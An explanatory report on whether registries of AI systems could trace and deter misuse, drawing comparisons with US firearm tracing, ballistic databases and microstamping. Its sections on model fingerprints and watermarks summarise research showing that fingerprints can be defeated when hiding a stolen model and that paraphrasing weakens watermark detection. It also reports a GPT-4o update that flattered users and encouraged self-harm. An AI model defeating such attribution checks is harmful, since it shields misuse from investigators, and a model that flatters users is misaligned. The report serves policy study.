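# Would registries of capable AI systems help trace and deter misuse?

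## What a registry is and how it could trace or deter misuse

A registry is a list that an authority keeps, or requires others to keep, linking each item to a responsible person or body. There are registries for cars, aircraft, medical devices, dangerous chemicals and companies. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) uses company registration as a basic example of their purpose. A company must name someone authorised to receive legal papers, so that anyone with a claim against it knows whom to contact.

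Researchers have proposed similar lists for artificial intelligence (AI), and several governments have begun to build them. Part of the appeal is that they could help trace misuse. If somebody uses an AI system to run a fraud or break into a hospital's network, a registry might lead investigators to that person, and people who expect to be caught might not try.

Firearms are the precedent with the most evidence. The US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) processed nearly 640,000 requests to trace a gun in fiscal year 2024, according to its *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025), and criminologists have studied gun laws for decades. The comparison with AI fails in several ways, some of them important.

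### Registers, dealer records, licences and logs

People use the word "registry" for arrangements that work quite differently. In a central register of owners, one office holds the list and can look up who has a given item. Under the National Firearms Act of 1934, the United States runs one for a narrow class of weapons that includes machine guns, short-barrelled shotguns and silencers. Congress has prohibited a national registry of most modern firearms, and *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) lists four provisions of federal law that do so.

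The country instead has sales records scattered among its licensed gun dealers. When police recover a gun, they can ask ATF to trace it to its first retail buyer. ATF uses the gun's markings to identify the manufacturer or importer, then follows the records through the wholesaler and dealer to the buyer. Some firms let ATF query their electronic records directly, but only by serial number, and the data stay with the firm. The process therefore traces one gun at a time and offers no way to list a person's guns by searching for their name.

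Scattered records can identify a suspect when a central list does not. After a gunman killed eleven people in Los Angeles County in January 2023, California's system returned no result for a gun from the scene, but an urgent federal trace then identified the suspect, according to ATF (2026).

A licence, unlike a registry, is permission that a person must obtain before holding or doing something. Licensing can work without a list of items, as when doctors are licensed without registering their stethoscopes, and a registry can accept every entry without judging whether the applicant is fit. The two are often combined. The Congressional Research Service notes that several US states use their gun licensing schemes as the basis for state registries. This makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a fall in crime after such a law might come from refusing guns to dangerous applicants rather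 than from tracing.

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers, the provider, can also keep a record, or log, of every request. Guns have no equivalent, because a dealer records the sale but learns nothing about what happens next. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, logs all use of its programming interface by default and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. They may contain the prompts and responses, though approved customers can have that content excluded.

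Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced compulsory 30-day data retention for its strongest models in 2026 and abandoned the policy within three months after corporate customers objected. Its replacement puts the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. AI logs are far more detailed than gun records but are kept for far less time. An investigator who contacts an AI provider after 40 days may find no logs, whereas US gun dealers must keep sales records for the whole life of the business under a rule that took effect in 2022. The previous requirement was 20 years.

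### What an AI register could list

One candidate is the model, the trained system itself. Models differ mainly in how people get access to them. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, and users reach it through an account. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, and run the model on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of arrangements between fully closed and fully open. It uses "open-weight" rather than the more familiar "open source" for most public releases, because developers seldom publish the training data and code as well.

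Misuse is much harder to trace when a developer releases a model's weights than when it hosts the model itself. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a company hosting a model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the copies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that after an open-weight release the developer can no longer observe how people use the model or attribute misuse to a source.

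The distinction between open-weight and closed models is less sharp than the labels suggest. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which have accounts and logs like any other provider. The largest open-weight models also need substantial computing power and expertise to run, which for now limits how many people can misuse them privately. Investigators mainly need to know where the model ran, and public weights matter because they let an offender choose where to run it.

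A second candidate for registration is the agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as browsing, sending messages or running code. The person or organisation that deploys an agent is its operator. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes "identity binding", in which someone verifies a legal identity and then links it to an agent or its actions, and compares this to number plates and vehicle registries. Thousands of copies of one model may be working for different people at the same moment, so it is unclear what a registry of agents should number. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching identifiers to instances, where an instance is roughly one user's session with its own history.

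Finally, an authority could register compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI models. It might keep a list of who owns which chips, or require cloud companies to know who rents them.

These registries would identify different people. A model's entry names its developer, who may have had nothing to do with a crime. An agent's entry names its operator. A chip's entry names its owner, and a cloud account names its tenant, either of whom might be running almost anything.

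### Two claims, and a separate purpose

The claim about tracing is that registration helps with attribution, or establishing which person or organisation is responsible for a harmful act. This is narrower than seeing what happened. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) observe that one can watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have no one to bring a case against, in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, which describes a national identity system for agents in China.

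The argument for deterrence is that the prospect of getting caught discourages misuse. Research on crime in general gives this reasonable support. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), published by the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, summarises work by the criminologist Daniel Nagin and concludes that the chance of getting caught deters people far more than the severity of the punishment. If so, even a mild penalty might deter misuse, provided the registry raised the odds of detection.

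But that research concerns police and prisons. It does not establish whether registries raise the odds of being caught enough for offenders to notice. Deterrence depends on that perception, so a registry will not deter offenders who have never heard of it or believe they can avoid it. Offenders who have an easy way around the registry may also simply use it. Chan, Wei and colleagues reasonably argue that attribution can discourage misuse, but they do not measure the effect.

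Deterrence also assumes that somebody meant to do harm, but an agent can cause harm its operator didn't intend. If the operator gives it a badly drafted goal, for example, it may harass customers or flood another company's servers. Tracing is still useful in such cases because it identifies the person who can switch the agent off, but the threat of punishment can at most make operators more careful.

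Most proposals for national registries of AI models are meant to let government know what exists, not to trace or deter misuse. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, wanted officials to know who was building the most powerful systems. A year later, McKernon and colleagues set out four aims for a registry, and tracing individual users was not among them. A registry could serve its intended purpose well and still be almost no use to investigators, because it would identify the company that made a model but not which of its millions of users had misused it.

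### The four links

Attribution through a register depends on a chain. The item must carry a mark that investigators can read (M). A record must exist for that mark (R). The record must name a real person (N). And that person must be the user, or lead to the user (U). The probability that all of this happens is a product:

P(attribution) = P(M) × P(R | M) × P(N | M, R) × P(U | M, R, N)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor after the first covers only the cases in which every earlier link succeeded. This matters because failures tend to occur together. Someone who files off a gun's serial number, for example, would probably also have bought the gun through a friend. Multiplying the four overall success rates treats the failures as unrelated and could give quite the wrong answer.

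A registry can fail to trace most cases even when each step usually works. In an invented example where each of four steps succeeds 80% of the time, 800 of 1,000 cases have a readable mark, 640 of those have a record, 512 of the records name a real person, and about 410 lead to the user. That is 41% of cases, and making one step perfect would raise the figure only to 51%.

A gun trace can lead directly to the user or only to the original buyer, as two American cases show. In July 2022 a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, and left his gun behind. ATF traced it to Robert Crimo III, who was both the buyer and the killer. In July 2024, after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in Butler, Pennsylvania, the trace identified the rifle's original purchaser. Agents were on their way to interview that person when further intelligence identified Thomas Matthew Crooks as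 the shooter. ATF chose these examples for a leaflet defending its tracing centre. In the leaflet, it also reports that roughly 75% of trace requests yield a usable lead, which is a looser standard than reaching the user.

Investigators can start a trace only once they have something to examine, which they may not if the offender takes the gun home. ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment (NFCTA)* includes a standing warning that police do not trace every gun used in crime and that some guns they trace were not used in one. The share of traces that succeed is therefore not a measure of how often tracing succeeds across all gun crimes.

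He and colleagues divide the problem for agents into two steps, from the action to the agent and from the agent to a legally responsible party. The four links cut it finer, and the last cut is worth having for a reason their own paper supplies. A record can lead to a definite legal person, a "straw principal", who is not the one actually responsible. Applied to guns and to AI, the chain looks roughly like this:

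| Link | Gun | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable mark | Serial number | Something in the harmful act that matches a provider's logs | Usually nothing that points to one user |
| Record | Dealer's record of the sale | Log of each request, while the provider keeps it | At most a record of the download |
| Real person | Buyer named on the dealer's form | Account holder, if the provider checked | Often nobody |
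| User | Buyer fired the gun or knows who had it | Account holder ran the agent or knows who did | Other evidence has to supply the name |

### Where guns and AI systems differ

The most obvious difference is that AI models can be copied. A serial number identifies one object, but a register entry for an open-weight model fits every unmodified copy, and confiscating one copy leaves the others in use. Agents can also start new instances. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues imagine a user telling one instance to run an influence campaign, and that instance creating many more, each working on a single target. Investigators would have to trace each later instance separately unless its identifier linked back to the first.

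People also use AI systems remotely. A shooter normally has to be within range, which gives police witnesses, cameras and a place to begin. The operator of an AI system may be on another continent, beyond the reach of the authority that keeps the register. Remote access also makes it harder to tell whether the registered holder is the user. The owner of a stolen gun can notice that it is gone, but someone whose AI account password is stolen may not notice, because the account still works. Willing reports that some of the misuse Anthropic gave as its reason for retaining data involved stolen credentials of this kind.

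The strongest reason to think tracing could work better for hosted AI models than it has for guns is that a provider's log can record the misuse as it happens, along with the account used. A gun may change hands several times in the years after its recorded sale, and US federal law does not require records of most of those later transfers.

Unlike a shooting, where police may find a weapon with a serial number, an AI incident leaves no object to recover. The victim of an agent has messages, network traffic or a damaged system, which may not show which provider's model was involved. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence split between the victim, who sees only the harm, and the provider, who sees only the account. Its example is a 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack,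 and OpenAI had separately noticed odd behaviour in one of its own tests. Nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI as the source, and the explanation emerged only when the two investigations connected.

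## Marks that identify a gun or an AI model

### Serial numbers

Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, licensed manufacturers and importers must put a serial number on every gun they make or bring into the United States. According to ATF, they engrave or cast it on the frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism. Replacing the barrel or grip therefore doesn't remove the number. Two manufacturers can use the same number, so a trace also needs the maker's name and the calibre, plus the importer if the gun came from abroad.

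Some offenders remove a gun's serial number. ATF's *National Tracing Center* (2023) counts 204,387 requests between 2000 and 2021 to trace guns with obliterated serial numbers, or 2.7% of all trace requests. The share peaked at 4.1% in 2004 and fell to 1.7% in 2021. The true share could be higher, since police have little reason to request a trace on a gun they can't identify.

Removing a serial number doesn't always make it unrecoverable. Stamping a number deforms the material underneath it, according to a test method from OSAC, a US body that develops forensic standards, and examiners can sometimes use chemicals to bring the characters back. ATF successfully traced 28% of the guns with obliterated numbers over those two decades, and 23% in 2021. Laboratories may restore a larger share of the numbers, because a trace can fail even after the number is restored if a dealer's record is missing.

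Examiners can also misread a restored serial number, and one wrong digit could lead investigators to trace the wrong gun. Waszczuk's *Misidentifications of Alphanumeric Characters in Serial Number Restorations* compiled results from 16 proficiency tests and found that participants gave different readings of samples marked with the same characters.

More traces fail because police send bad information about a gun than because someone deliberately removed its serial number. Police submitted about 1.92 million guns for tracing between 2017 and 2021, according to ATF's *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024). ATF couldn't find a buyer in 2.5% of cases because the serial number was partial, incomplete or obliterated, and in another 7.2% because police had sent incomplete or invalid information about the gun. Police initially misidentify about 30% of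 guns in their requests, although ATF's staff can correct most of these mistakes. Leaving aside guns too old for the marking rules, identification, the first step in a trace, seems to succeed for roughly 90% of the guns that police submit.

### Databases of cartridge cases

After many shootings, police have no gun to trace, only spent cartridge cases, the metal shells that a semi-automatic pistol ejects as it fires. The gun scratches each case in a distinctive way, so an examiner can compare two cases and judge whether the same gun fired both. Maryland and New York tried to register these scratches as a second identifying mark.

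A Maryland law from 2000 required manufacturers to test-fire every handgun they shipped to the state and pack the spent cartridge case in a sealed container. When a dealer sold the gun, the case went to the state police, who photographed it for a database. In theory, an investigator could submit a cartridge case from a murder scene and learn which gun had fired it, even if the killer had taken the gun.

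The collection eventually held 304,548 cartridge cases and produced 26 matches, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2015). Cox reports in *Md. ends gun ‘fingerprint’ database after 15 failed years* that investigators already knew which gun they were looking for in all 26, so even these matches did not work as lawmakers had hoped. In the first, in 2004, detectives thought that a murder suspect's girlfriend had bought the weapon a month before the killing. They pulled her gun's cartridge case from the collection and it matched, but police had already arrested and charged the suspect.

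The state put the hit rate at 0.0085%, compared with 1.8% for its DNA database. That comparison is a bit unfair, since most of the handguns in the collection were probably never used in a crime. The share of searches that produced a hit is a better measure. An early report on the news site Police1 gives six hits from more than 160 searches in Maryland and none from 203 in New York.

Poor images were part of the problem. The software sometimes returned hundreds of possible matches for a single case. The size of the collection made this worse, because every additional gun adds another chance of a false match. If software wrongly matched only one gun in a thousand (an invented figure), a search of 300,000 guns would return about 300 false matches.

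Maryland stopped photographing the cases in 2007 but kept collecting them for eight more years, until they filled three rooms of an old fallout shelter. It sued the system's manufacturer for $1.9 million and settled for $390,000. The programme cost roughly $5 million, and the legislature repealed it in 2015. State police had argued that it still had potential, and one of their forensic scientists told Cox that the oldest guns in the collection were only then reaching the age at which guns tend to turn up in crimes. That may be right, but the database didn't record who had bought each gun, so even with a perfect match, police would have had to search separately for the buyer.

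New York's version did no better. The state's rifle and pistol association said in the Rockland Times' *Cuomo Asks Legislature to Scrap Worthless Bullet Tracking System* (2012) that the system had collected more than 356,000 cases since March 2001 without solving a crime. The governor's spokesman told Newsday (2012) that it had made only a few matches and solved no associated crimes, and pointed out that many crime guns are stolen or come from other states. New York stopped funding the system that year.

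Estimates of what New York spent differ. The association's estimate was nearly $44 million. A repeal bill in the New York State Senate, *An act to repeal section 396-ff of the general business law*, put the cost at $4 million to set up and about $4 million a year to run, which comes to the same total after ten years. State officials gave a running cost of only $1.2 million a year, according to Firearms News, but even that would come to about $13 million over eleven years, which is a lot for a system that solved no crimes.

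### The network that links shootings

The federal government has a more successful system that uses the same kind of evidence, the National Integrated Ballistic Information Network (NIBIN), which ATF set up in 1997. It holds images of cartridge cases found at crime scenes or produced by test-firing guns that police have recovered. It has no images collected when guns are made or sold. NIBIN contains about 7.7 million pieces of evidence, according to ATF's *National Integrated Ballistic Information Network*.

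Software compares each new image with those already in the network and lists the most similar. A trained technician reviews the list and may declare a "lead", meaning that the same gun may have fired both cases. If a court needs more certainty, a firearms examiner compares the actual cases under a microscope, and a confirmed match becomes a "hit". ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025* reports 623,142 new entries, 193,269 leads and 3,849 hits for the year. Examiners check only some of the leads, so the much lower number of hits doesn't mean that the other leads were wrong.

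NIBIN has an advantage over the state databases because every item in it has some connection to a criminal investigation, and people often use the same gun in several crimes. Maryland was searching for a few crime guns among hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones.

A lead may not solve a case, and ATF's totals don't show how many leads resulted in a conviction. ATF's *Recommendations and Future Enhancements* (2023) acknowledges that researchers are still studying how often examiners declare false matches and that defendants have challenged this evidence in court. It also notes that revolvers, which make up 11% of traced crime guns, generally leave no cartridge cases behind.

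### Microstamping

Microstamping would add a deliberate mark to the accidental scratches that ballistic matching relies on. The firing pin carries a microscopic code and stamps it on each cartridge case, so police could in principle read the code at the scene and trace the gun without recovering it.

California has formally required this for years, with little result. Its first mandate took effect in 2013 and made it virtually impossible for manufacturers to add new semi-automatic pistols to the state's approved list, according to the California Rifle & Pistol Association's *New Handguns Added to California Roster Pursuant to Boland v. Bonta* (2026). The association opposes the mandate, but the state's actions partly support its account. A 2023 law removed the old requirement, and in September 2026 California added 25 pistol models to the list after a court case.

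The 2023 law replaced the old mandate with a conditional one. According to the California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping*, from January 2028 dealers may sell newly made or newly delivered semi-automatic pistols only if the pistols can microstamp. The rule applies only if the department first finds that the technology works and that people can buy it. The department made the first finding in July 2025 and must decide on the second by July 2027.

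Other states are harder to summarise because sources appear to conflict on New Jersey. *Microstamping for New Handguns*, by the gun-control group Everytown, lists New York as having adopted the policy and New Jersey as not having adopted it. The NRA's *New Jersey Implements Futile Attempt at Solving Crimes Where Firearms are Discharged* (2024) reports that New Jersey has put a microstamping law into effect. The two groups may be counting different kinds of law. No state has yet produced evidence that microstamping solves crimes.

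### Fingerprints for AI models

An open-weight model's closest equivalent to a serial number is a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can calculate from the model's files. Identical files give the same hash, so a match confirms an exact copy. But changing even one weight gives a completely different hash. A hash therefore can't identify a model that has been modified, which people often do by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data).

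A model fingerprint should survive such changes. It is a pattern in how the model responds, and checking one takes three steps:

1. The developer chooses some secret prompts and trains the model to give an unusual answer to each. Alternatively, the developer plants nothing and simply records how the model naturally responds to certain prompts.
2. An investigator sends the same prompts to the suspect model.
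3. The investigator counts the matching answers and calculates how likely an unrelated model would be to match as often by chance.

A fingerprint can still be convincing after fine-tuning has erased most of it. Suppose the fingerprint is ten secret prompts with planted answers, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving each answer. If fine-tuning has made the suspect model forget seven of the ten, three matches remain. The chance that an unrelated model would match at least three is about 1 in 9,000, assuming that the answers are independent.

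Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 24,576 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, without making it noticeably worse. The fingerprints persisted through ordinary fine-tuning. Patterns that nobody planted can also identify a model. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2025), in *LLMmap*, distinguished 42 versions of language models with over 95% accuracy using as few as eight queries. An error rate of up to 5% is still far too high for a match to justify an accusation on its own.

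These results mostly concern people who are not trying to hide. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), also by Nasery and colleagues, considered someone who hosts a stolen model and wants to conceal its origin. The researchers defeated all ten fingerprinting schemes they examined, and the models stayed useful. This test is more relevant to tracing misuse, since criminals have a strong reason to hide.

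Fingerprinting also requires the investigator to send prompts to the suspect model, which the victim of an AI agent usually cannot do. A fingerprint becomes useful once police have seized a computer or found the service that the offender used, much as a serial number becomes useful once they have the gun.

### Tests of ancestry

Developers don't always plant a fingerprint, and a register might list a base model but none of the thousands of versions that other people have made from it. Researchers have therefore developed tests for whether one model derives from another.

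With access to both models' weights, the evidence that they are related can be very strong. Training starts from random numbers, so the internal units of two separately trained models should not be in the same order. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Their test measures how closely the two models correspond, then shuffles one model's units many times and measures again after each shuffle. If the models were trained separately, the probability that the real order would give a closer correspondence than all of 999 shuffled ones is 1 in 1,000. Their tests correctly identified every related pair among 210 pairs of open-weight models.

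An investigator who can only query the suspect model has a harder task. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives two models the same prompts and measures how often their outputs agree. Unrelated models also agree quite often, because most of them finish an ordinary sentence in the same way, so the test checks whether the agreement is higher than unrelated models would produce. Across more than 600 models, the test identified 80–90% of the derived ones, and 90–95% of its positive results were correct.

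Another method relies on the order in which a model was trained on its data. Models tend to retain text from late in training better than text from early on, and fine-tuning doesn't entirely erase the difference. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, tested more than 40 fine-tuned models for traces of the parent model's training order. For all but six, the probability of the result arising by chance was around one in a hundred million or less. The method requires the developer to have shuffled the data randomly and kept a record of the order.

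Maryland's problem with false matches could easily recur with AI models. A test with a 1% false-positive rate may be accurate enough to check whether a suspect model came from one particular parent. But the same test would produce about ten false matches if investigators ran it against a register of 1,000 unrelated models. Investigators can require stronger evidence before declaring a match, but then they will miss more of the models that fine-tuning has changed the most.

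### Watermarks in text

A watermark is part of the text a model writes, so the victim of a fraud may already have the evidence. Microstamping is similar in this respect. Google has used a watermark called SynthID on text from its Gemini models.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) described a simple way to watermark text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from many candidates. At every step, the watermarking software uses a secret key and the preceding text to sort the candidates into new "green" and "red" lists, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens in the text.

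If a fraction γ of all tokens is green at each step, then a text of T tokens should contain about γT green ones by chance. The detector calculates how far the actual number, G, is above this:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If half of all tokens are green, a 200-token text without the watermark would contain 100 green tokens on average. If the detector finds 140, z is about 5.7, a score that text without the watermark would reach roughly once in a hundred million times.

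Suppose someone paraphrases the text and the count falls to 120. The score drops to 2.8, which unmarked text would reach about three times in a thousand. That might justify a closer look at one letter, but a company that scanned a million unmarked messages would wrongly flag about 3,000. The detector would need four times as much paraphrased text to restore the original level of confidence.

Experiments with real paraphrasing support this. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that after people thoroughly rewrote watermarked text, detection took 800 tokens on average, or about 600 words, with the false-positive rate set at one in 100,000. A long report might contain that much text, but a fraudulent text message won't. At 30 tokens, even unaltered text with a watermark as strong as the one in the example above would get a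 score that ordinary text reaches about 2% of the time.

Watermarks also depend on who runs the model. A provider can add one to everything its servers produce. With an open-weight model, the user chooses the software that generates the text and can leave the watermark out. Researchers have tried building watermarks into the weights themselves, but have had trouble making them survive later changes to the model.

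### What a mark can name

Unlike a serial number, most AI marks are shared by many copies. A fingerprint or ancestry test might establish that a fraudster's model derives from Llama, which narrows the suspects only to people who have downloaded Llama or one of its descendants. The test could still help to link cases. If two groups of victims lost money to services running the same unusual fine-tuned model, investigators might suspect a single offender, just as a NIBIN lead suggests that one gun was used in two shootings. The inference is weaker for AI because two strangers can run copies of the same model at the same time, which they can't do with a gun.

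If a provider used the same watermark key for every customer, an investigator who found the watermark in a fraudulent letter would know which company to ask, but the company would still need a log showing whose account had produced the text. A provider could instead give each customer a different key, so that the watermark would identify the account.

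## Tracing a gun to its first buyer, and the time from sale to crime

A serial number identifies a gun, but police need sales records to find out who bought it. ATF is the only federal agency that may request those records from gun businesses to trace a crime gun. Its National Tracing Center, set up in 1972, may trace a gun only for a law enforcement agency conducting a genuine criminal investigation.

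### From the police request to the sale form

ATF's *National Tracing Center Overview* (2023) describes the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. Police send ATF the gun's make, model, calibre and serial number, usually through a website called eTrace.
2. ATF's staff check the description against reference tables and correct it if they can.
3. They search the data that ATF already holds, including earlier traces, reports of stolen guns and the records of dealers that have closed. A match may end the trace early.
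4. If they find nothing, they ask the manufacturer or importer where the gun went. That usually leads to a wholesaler, whose records lead to a dealer.
5. The dealer finds Form 4473, which the buyer filled in at the time of the sale, and gives ATF the buyer's details.
6. ATF sends the buyer's name and the gun's sales history to the police.

Some traces skip most of these steps. Dealers must tell ATF when somebody buys two or more handguns within five business days, so if one of those guns turns up at a crime scene, ATF may already have the buyer's name. ATF completed 7% of traces in 2021 using these reports. But its policy was to delete the names after two years unless a trace had linked the gun to a crime, and about half of the traced guns from such sales turn up more than two years after the sale. In 2023, ATF recommended keeping the names for five years.

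A rule that Congress added in 1994 gives each business 24 hours to answer a request. If a dealer fails to answer, ATF can make it hand over three years of records and send new ones every month. As of 2023, ATF had not needed to do this for two decades.

ATF says it often finds the buyer within hours, and it works around the clock on urgent cases such as mass shootings. Urgent requests made up about 1% of the total between 2017 and 2021. The average time for all requests was longer, but it stayed below 18 days in every year from 2000 to 2021. Traces were getting slower by the end of that period. According to ATF, requests rose by 64% between 2011 and 2021 while the tracing centre's budget fell by 22% after inflation. Staff were still contacting businesses by phone, fax and email.

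### Closed dealers and second-hand guns

A dealer that goes out of business without a successor must send its records to ATF within 30 days. ATF received 1.28 million trace requests in 2022 and 2023 and used these records to complete 46% of them, according to ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*. Without the rule, a large share of those traces would probably have failed.

The archive is huge and hard to use. ATF held about 1.3 billion images of records in June 2025 and was receiving roughly 6.8 million more records each month, according to ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026). ATF doesn't use software to make the text searchable, and it had a backlog of 47 million pages at the end of 2021.

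The share of successful traces that relied on records more than 20 years old fell from a quarter in fiscal year 2015 to 11% in fiscal 2025. That was still about 51,000 traces, all of which would have failed if ATF and the dealers had already destroyed the records. A rule that ATF proposed in 2026 might allow them to do so.

AI companies go out of business too. If a register left all the logs with providers and had no rule like the one for gun dealers, the evidence could be lost when a company closed.

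A trace normally ends at the first retail buyer. Sometimes an owner sells or pawns a gun to a dealer, who resells it. The resale also produces a record, but the manufacturer's and wholesaler's records don't lead to it. ATF therefore makes some dealers report the used guns they take in. A dealer has to report if, in the previous year, ATF traced at least 25 guns to it that police had recovered within three years of sale.

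These reports describe the gun and give its serial number but don't name any buyer. If the gun later turns up in a crime, ATF knows which dealer to ask. Its programme for resold guns helped ATF trace 38,573 guns to a more recent buyer in 2021, three times as many as in 2017. The programme can't help with private sales, which usually go unrecorded.

### How often a trace reaches a buyer

Police asked ATF to trace nearly three million guns that they had recovered in the United States between 2017 and 2023. Over that period, the share that ATF traced to a buyer rose from about three-quarters to four-fifths.

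| Year of recovery | Guns submitted | Traced to a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 337,903 | 74.7% |
| 2018 | 354,195 | 76.0% |
| 2019 | 365,937 | 76.1% |
| 2020 | 404,518 | 78.4% |
| 2021 | 460,024 | 79.5% |
| 2022 | 521,559 | 79.3% |
| 2023 | 515,121 | 79.8% |

These figures leave out duplicate requests, guns from buyback schemes and guns recovered abroad. ATF's fiscal-year totals appear to include them, which makes its success rate look lower. In fiscal 2024, ATF conducted 614,995 traces and identified a buyer in 464,325 of them, or 75.5%. That is probably the source of the "roughly 75%" in its leaflet. The fact sheet's total of nearly 640,000 for that year would imply about 73%. In fiscal 2025, ATF identified a buyer 477,401 times, or for about 73% of the 654,879 requests it received.

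The improvement since 2000 is much larger. According to ATF, 48% of all requests led to a buyer in 2000, compared with 71% in 2021. One reason is that police now send better descriptions. Another is that fewer requests involve guns made before the Gun Control Act. Those guns made up 12% of requests in 2000, more than thirty years after the law passed, and 3% in 2021.

A new AI register would also start with many systems unregistered. AI models go out of date much faster than guns, so this might be a problem for years rather than decades, at least where offenders want the most capable models.

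Traces can fail for several reasons. Between 2017 and 2021, bad descriptions and unreadable serial numbers stopped nearly 10% of traces. Another 5.0% failed because a dealer had no record of the gun, and 3.4% because the gun was too old to trace. ATF lists a further 3.4% under "other".

The remaining 1.3% led to a government body, often a police force, instead of a private buyer. Some police guns end up in crimes. Among guns traced between 2019 and 2023, ATF counted 25,414 that had once been police or other government weapons, or had been held by police as evidence. Ten states require police to sell guns they no longer need as evidence.

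Excluding guns that police couldn't identify properly and guns that were too old, ATF traced 89% to a buyer. This figure corresponds roughly to the second and third links in the chain of attribution (a record exists, and it names a real person), which are fairly strong for guns.

Bad bookkeeping probably explains some of the missing records. The most common violation ATF's inspectors found in fiscal 2025 was a failure to keep accurate, complete and timely records of guns coming in and going out. They cited it 40,763 times, although more than half of the 8,472 inspections found no violations.

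Success also varies by state. Between 2017 and 2021, ATF found a buyer for 85% of the guns from Wisconsin but only 62% of those from California and 60% of those from Hawaii. The age of the guns may partly explain the difference. Four of the five states with the lowest success rates (Hawaii, Connecticut, New Jersey and New York) were also among the five where traced guns had gone the longest since their last known sale.

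### The buyer and the person found with the gun

When ATF counts a trace as successful, the buyer it has identified is usually not the person who had the gun. In ATF's figures for 2022 and 2023, it traced 824,825 of 1,036,680 guns (79.6%) to a buyer.

| What police and ATF found | Guns | Share of all guns submitted |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded buyer had the gun | 105,956 | 10.2% |
| Someone else had the gun | 460,173 | 44.4% |
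| ATF identified the buyer, but police had no known possessor | 258,694 | 25.0% |
| ATF did not identify a buyer | 211,855 | 20.4% |

So the buyer listed in the records was the person found with the gun in about one case in ten. That figure may be a little low, because some of the guns without a known possessor could have been the buyer's. Among the guns for which ATF and the police identified both the buyer and the possessor, they were the same person 19% of the time.

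Even these figures depend on how carefully police fill in the request. ATF recorded a possessor other than the buyer for 79% of the guns traced in Wichita between 2017 and 2021, but for only 4% in Winston-Salem. Police in Winston-Salem probably seldom tell ATF who had the gun, since it's hard to believe that nearly every gun traced there was still with its buyer.

The buyer's name can be useful even when someone else possessed the gun. The buyer may know who has the gun now, or be able to show that somebody stole it. If the buyer bought it on someone else's behalf, investigators have found a second suspect. When the buyer and possessor were different people, half of the buyers lived within 18 miles of the possessor. That makes some connection between them more plausible, though in a large city many strangers live within 18 miles of each other. Another 18% of the buyers lived more than 300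 miles from the possessor.

Tracing a gun to its sale can also help investigators even when they already know who the shooter was. After a shooter killed six people at the Covenant School in Nashville in March 2023, ATF traced the guns to the dealers who had sold them. Investigators went to the shops the same morning, interviewed staff, reviewed surveillance footage, and confirmed that the shooter had acted alone.

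None of this evidence shows how often a trace solves a crime. ATF's success rate measures how often a trace identifies a buyer, whether or not the buyer's name helps the investigation.

### Time-to-crime

Time-to-crime is the time between a gun's last known retail sale and its recovery by police. The name is slightly misleading because someone may have used the gun in a crime long before police recovered it. If ballistic evidence links the gun to an earlier shooting, ATF can also measure the time from the sale to the first known shooting.

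The median time-to-crime halved between 2017 and 2021 and has since risen part of the way back, according to ATF.

| Year of recovery | Median time-to-crime | Under one year | Under three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 4.2 years | 19.3% | 40.0% |
| 2021 | 2.1 years | 32.3% | 53.9% |
| 2022 | 2.2 years | 25.0% | 54.2% |
| 2023 | 2.9 years | 20.2% | 49.2% |

The figures for 2023 don't quite agree. If the median is 2.9 years, at least half of the guns should have gone from sale to crime in under three years. The discrepancy is too small to affect the overall trend.

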